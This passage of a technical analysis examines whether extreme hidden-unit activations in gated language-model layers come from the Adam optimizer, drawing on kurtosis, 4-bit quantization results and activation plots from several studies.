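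The shared-axes effect that Elhage and colleagues found doesn't apply to hidden units either, because each unit belongs to a single layer, so layers cannot reinforce one another's axes.

Adam could still affect which channels a hidden unit reads and writes, since the entries of the unit's three weight vectors correspond to residual channels. This might explain why unit 1417 in Llama 3.2 1B relies so heavily on channel 894 instead of a direction spread evenly over all 2,048 channels, but it wouldn't explain why a single unit produces the spike.

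A direct test would train the same gated model with different optimizers and compare the kurtosis and gate–value cosines of its hidden units. None of these studies did this. Park and colleagues report kurtosis, but their figures must be for the inputs to the attention and feed-forward layers rather than the hidden units, because a value of 0.04 is far below what even an untrained gated layer would have.

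Their quantization results give indirect evidence that extreme hidden values can arise without Adam. Rotating only the hidden vectors lowered the 4-bit perplexity of the all-Muon model from about a million to 24.5, so extreme hidden values caused most of the damage in a model that never used Adam. The same rotation lowered the full recipe's 4-bit perplexity from 45.9 to 19.3 after a trillion tokens. Rotation would also help an ordinary heavy-tailed layer, so these gains show that hidden extremes remained but not how much training added to them.

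Activation plots for the two trillion-token models support the same conclusion. Park and colleagues plotted the inputs to the weight matrices in four layers over a few hundred tokens. In the deepest layer, the input to the down-projection reached about 80 in the Adam model and about 5,000 in the outlier-safe model. The inputs to the gate projection in that layer stayed below about 0.4 in the outlier-safe model, compared with about 8 in the Adam model, so no single residual channel had a matching extreme value. In the other three layers, the outlier-safe model's hidden values were smaller than the Adam model's.

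The two maxima are not directly comparable, because a unit's scale is partly arbitrary and the recipes may produce weight vectors of different lengths. The outlier-safe recipe changes the normalization and the embeddings as well as the optimizer. Still, a model can have hidden values in the thousands even when its residual activations are almost Gaussian. Liu's smaller model also kept a hidden kurtosis near 1,900 after the residual outliers had gone.
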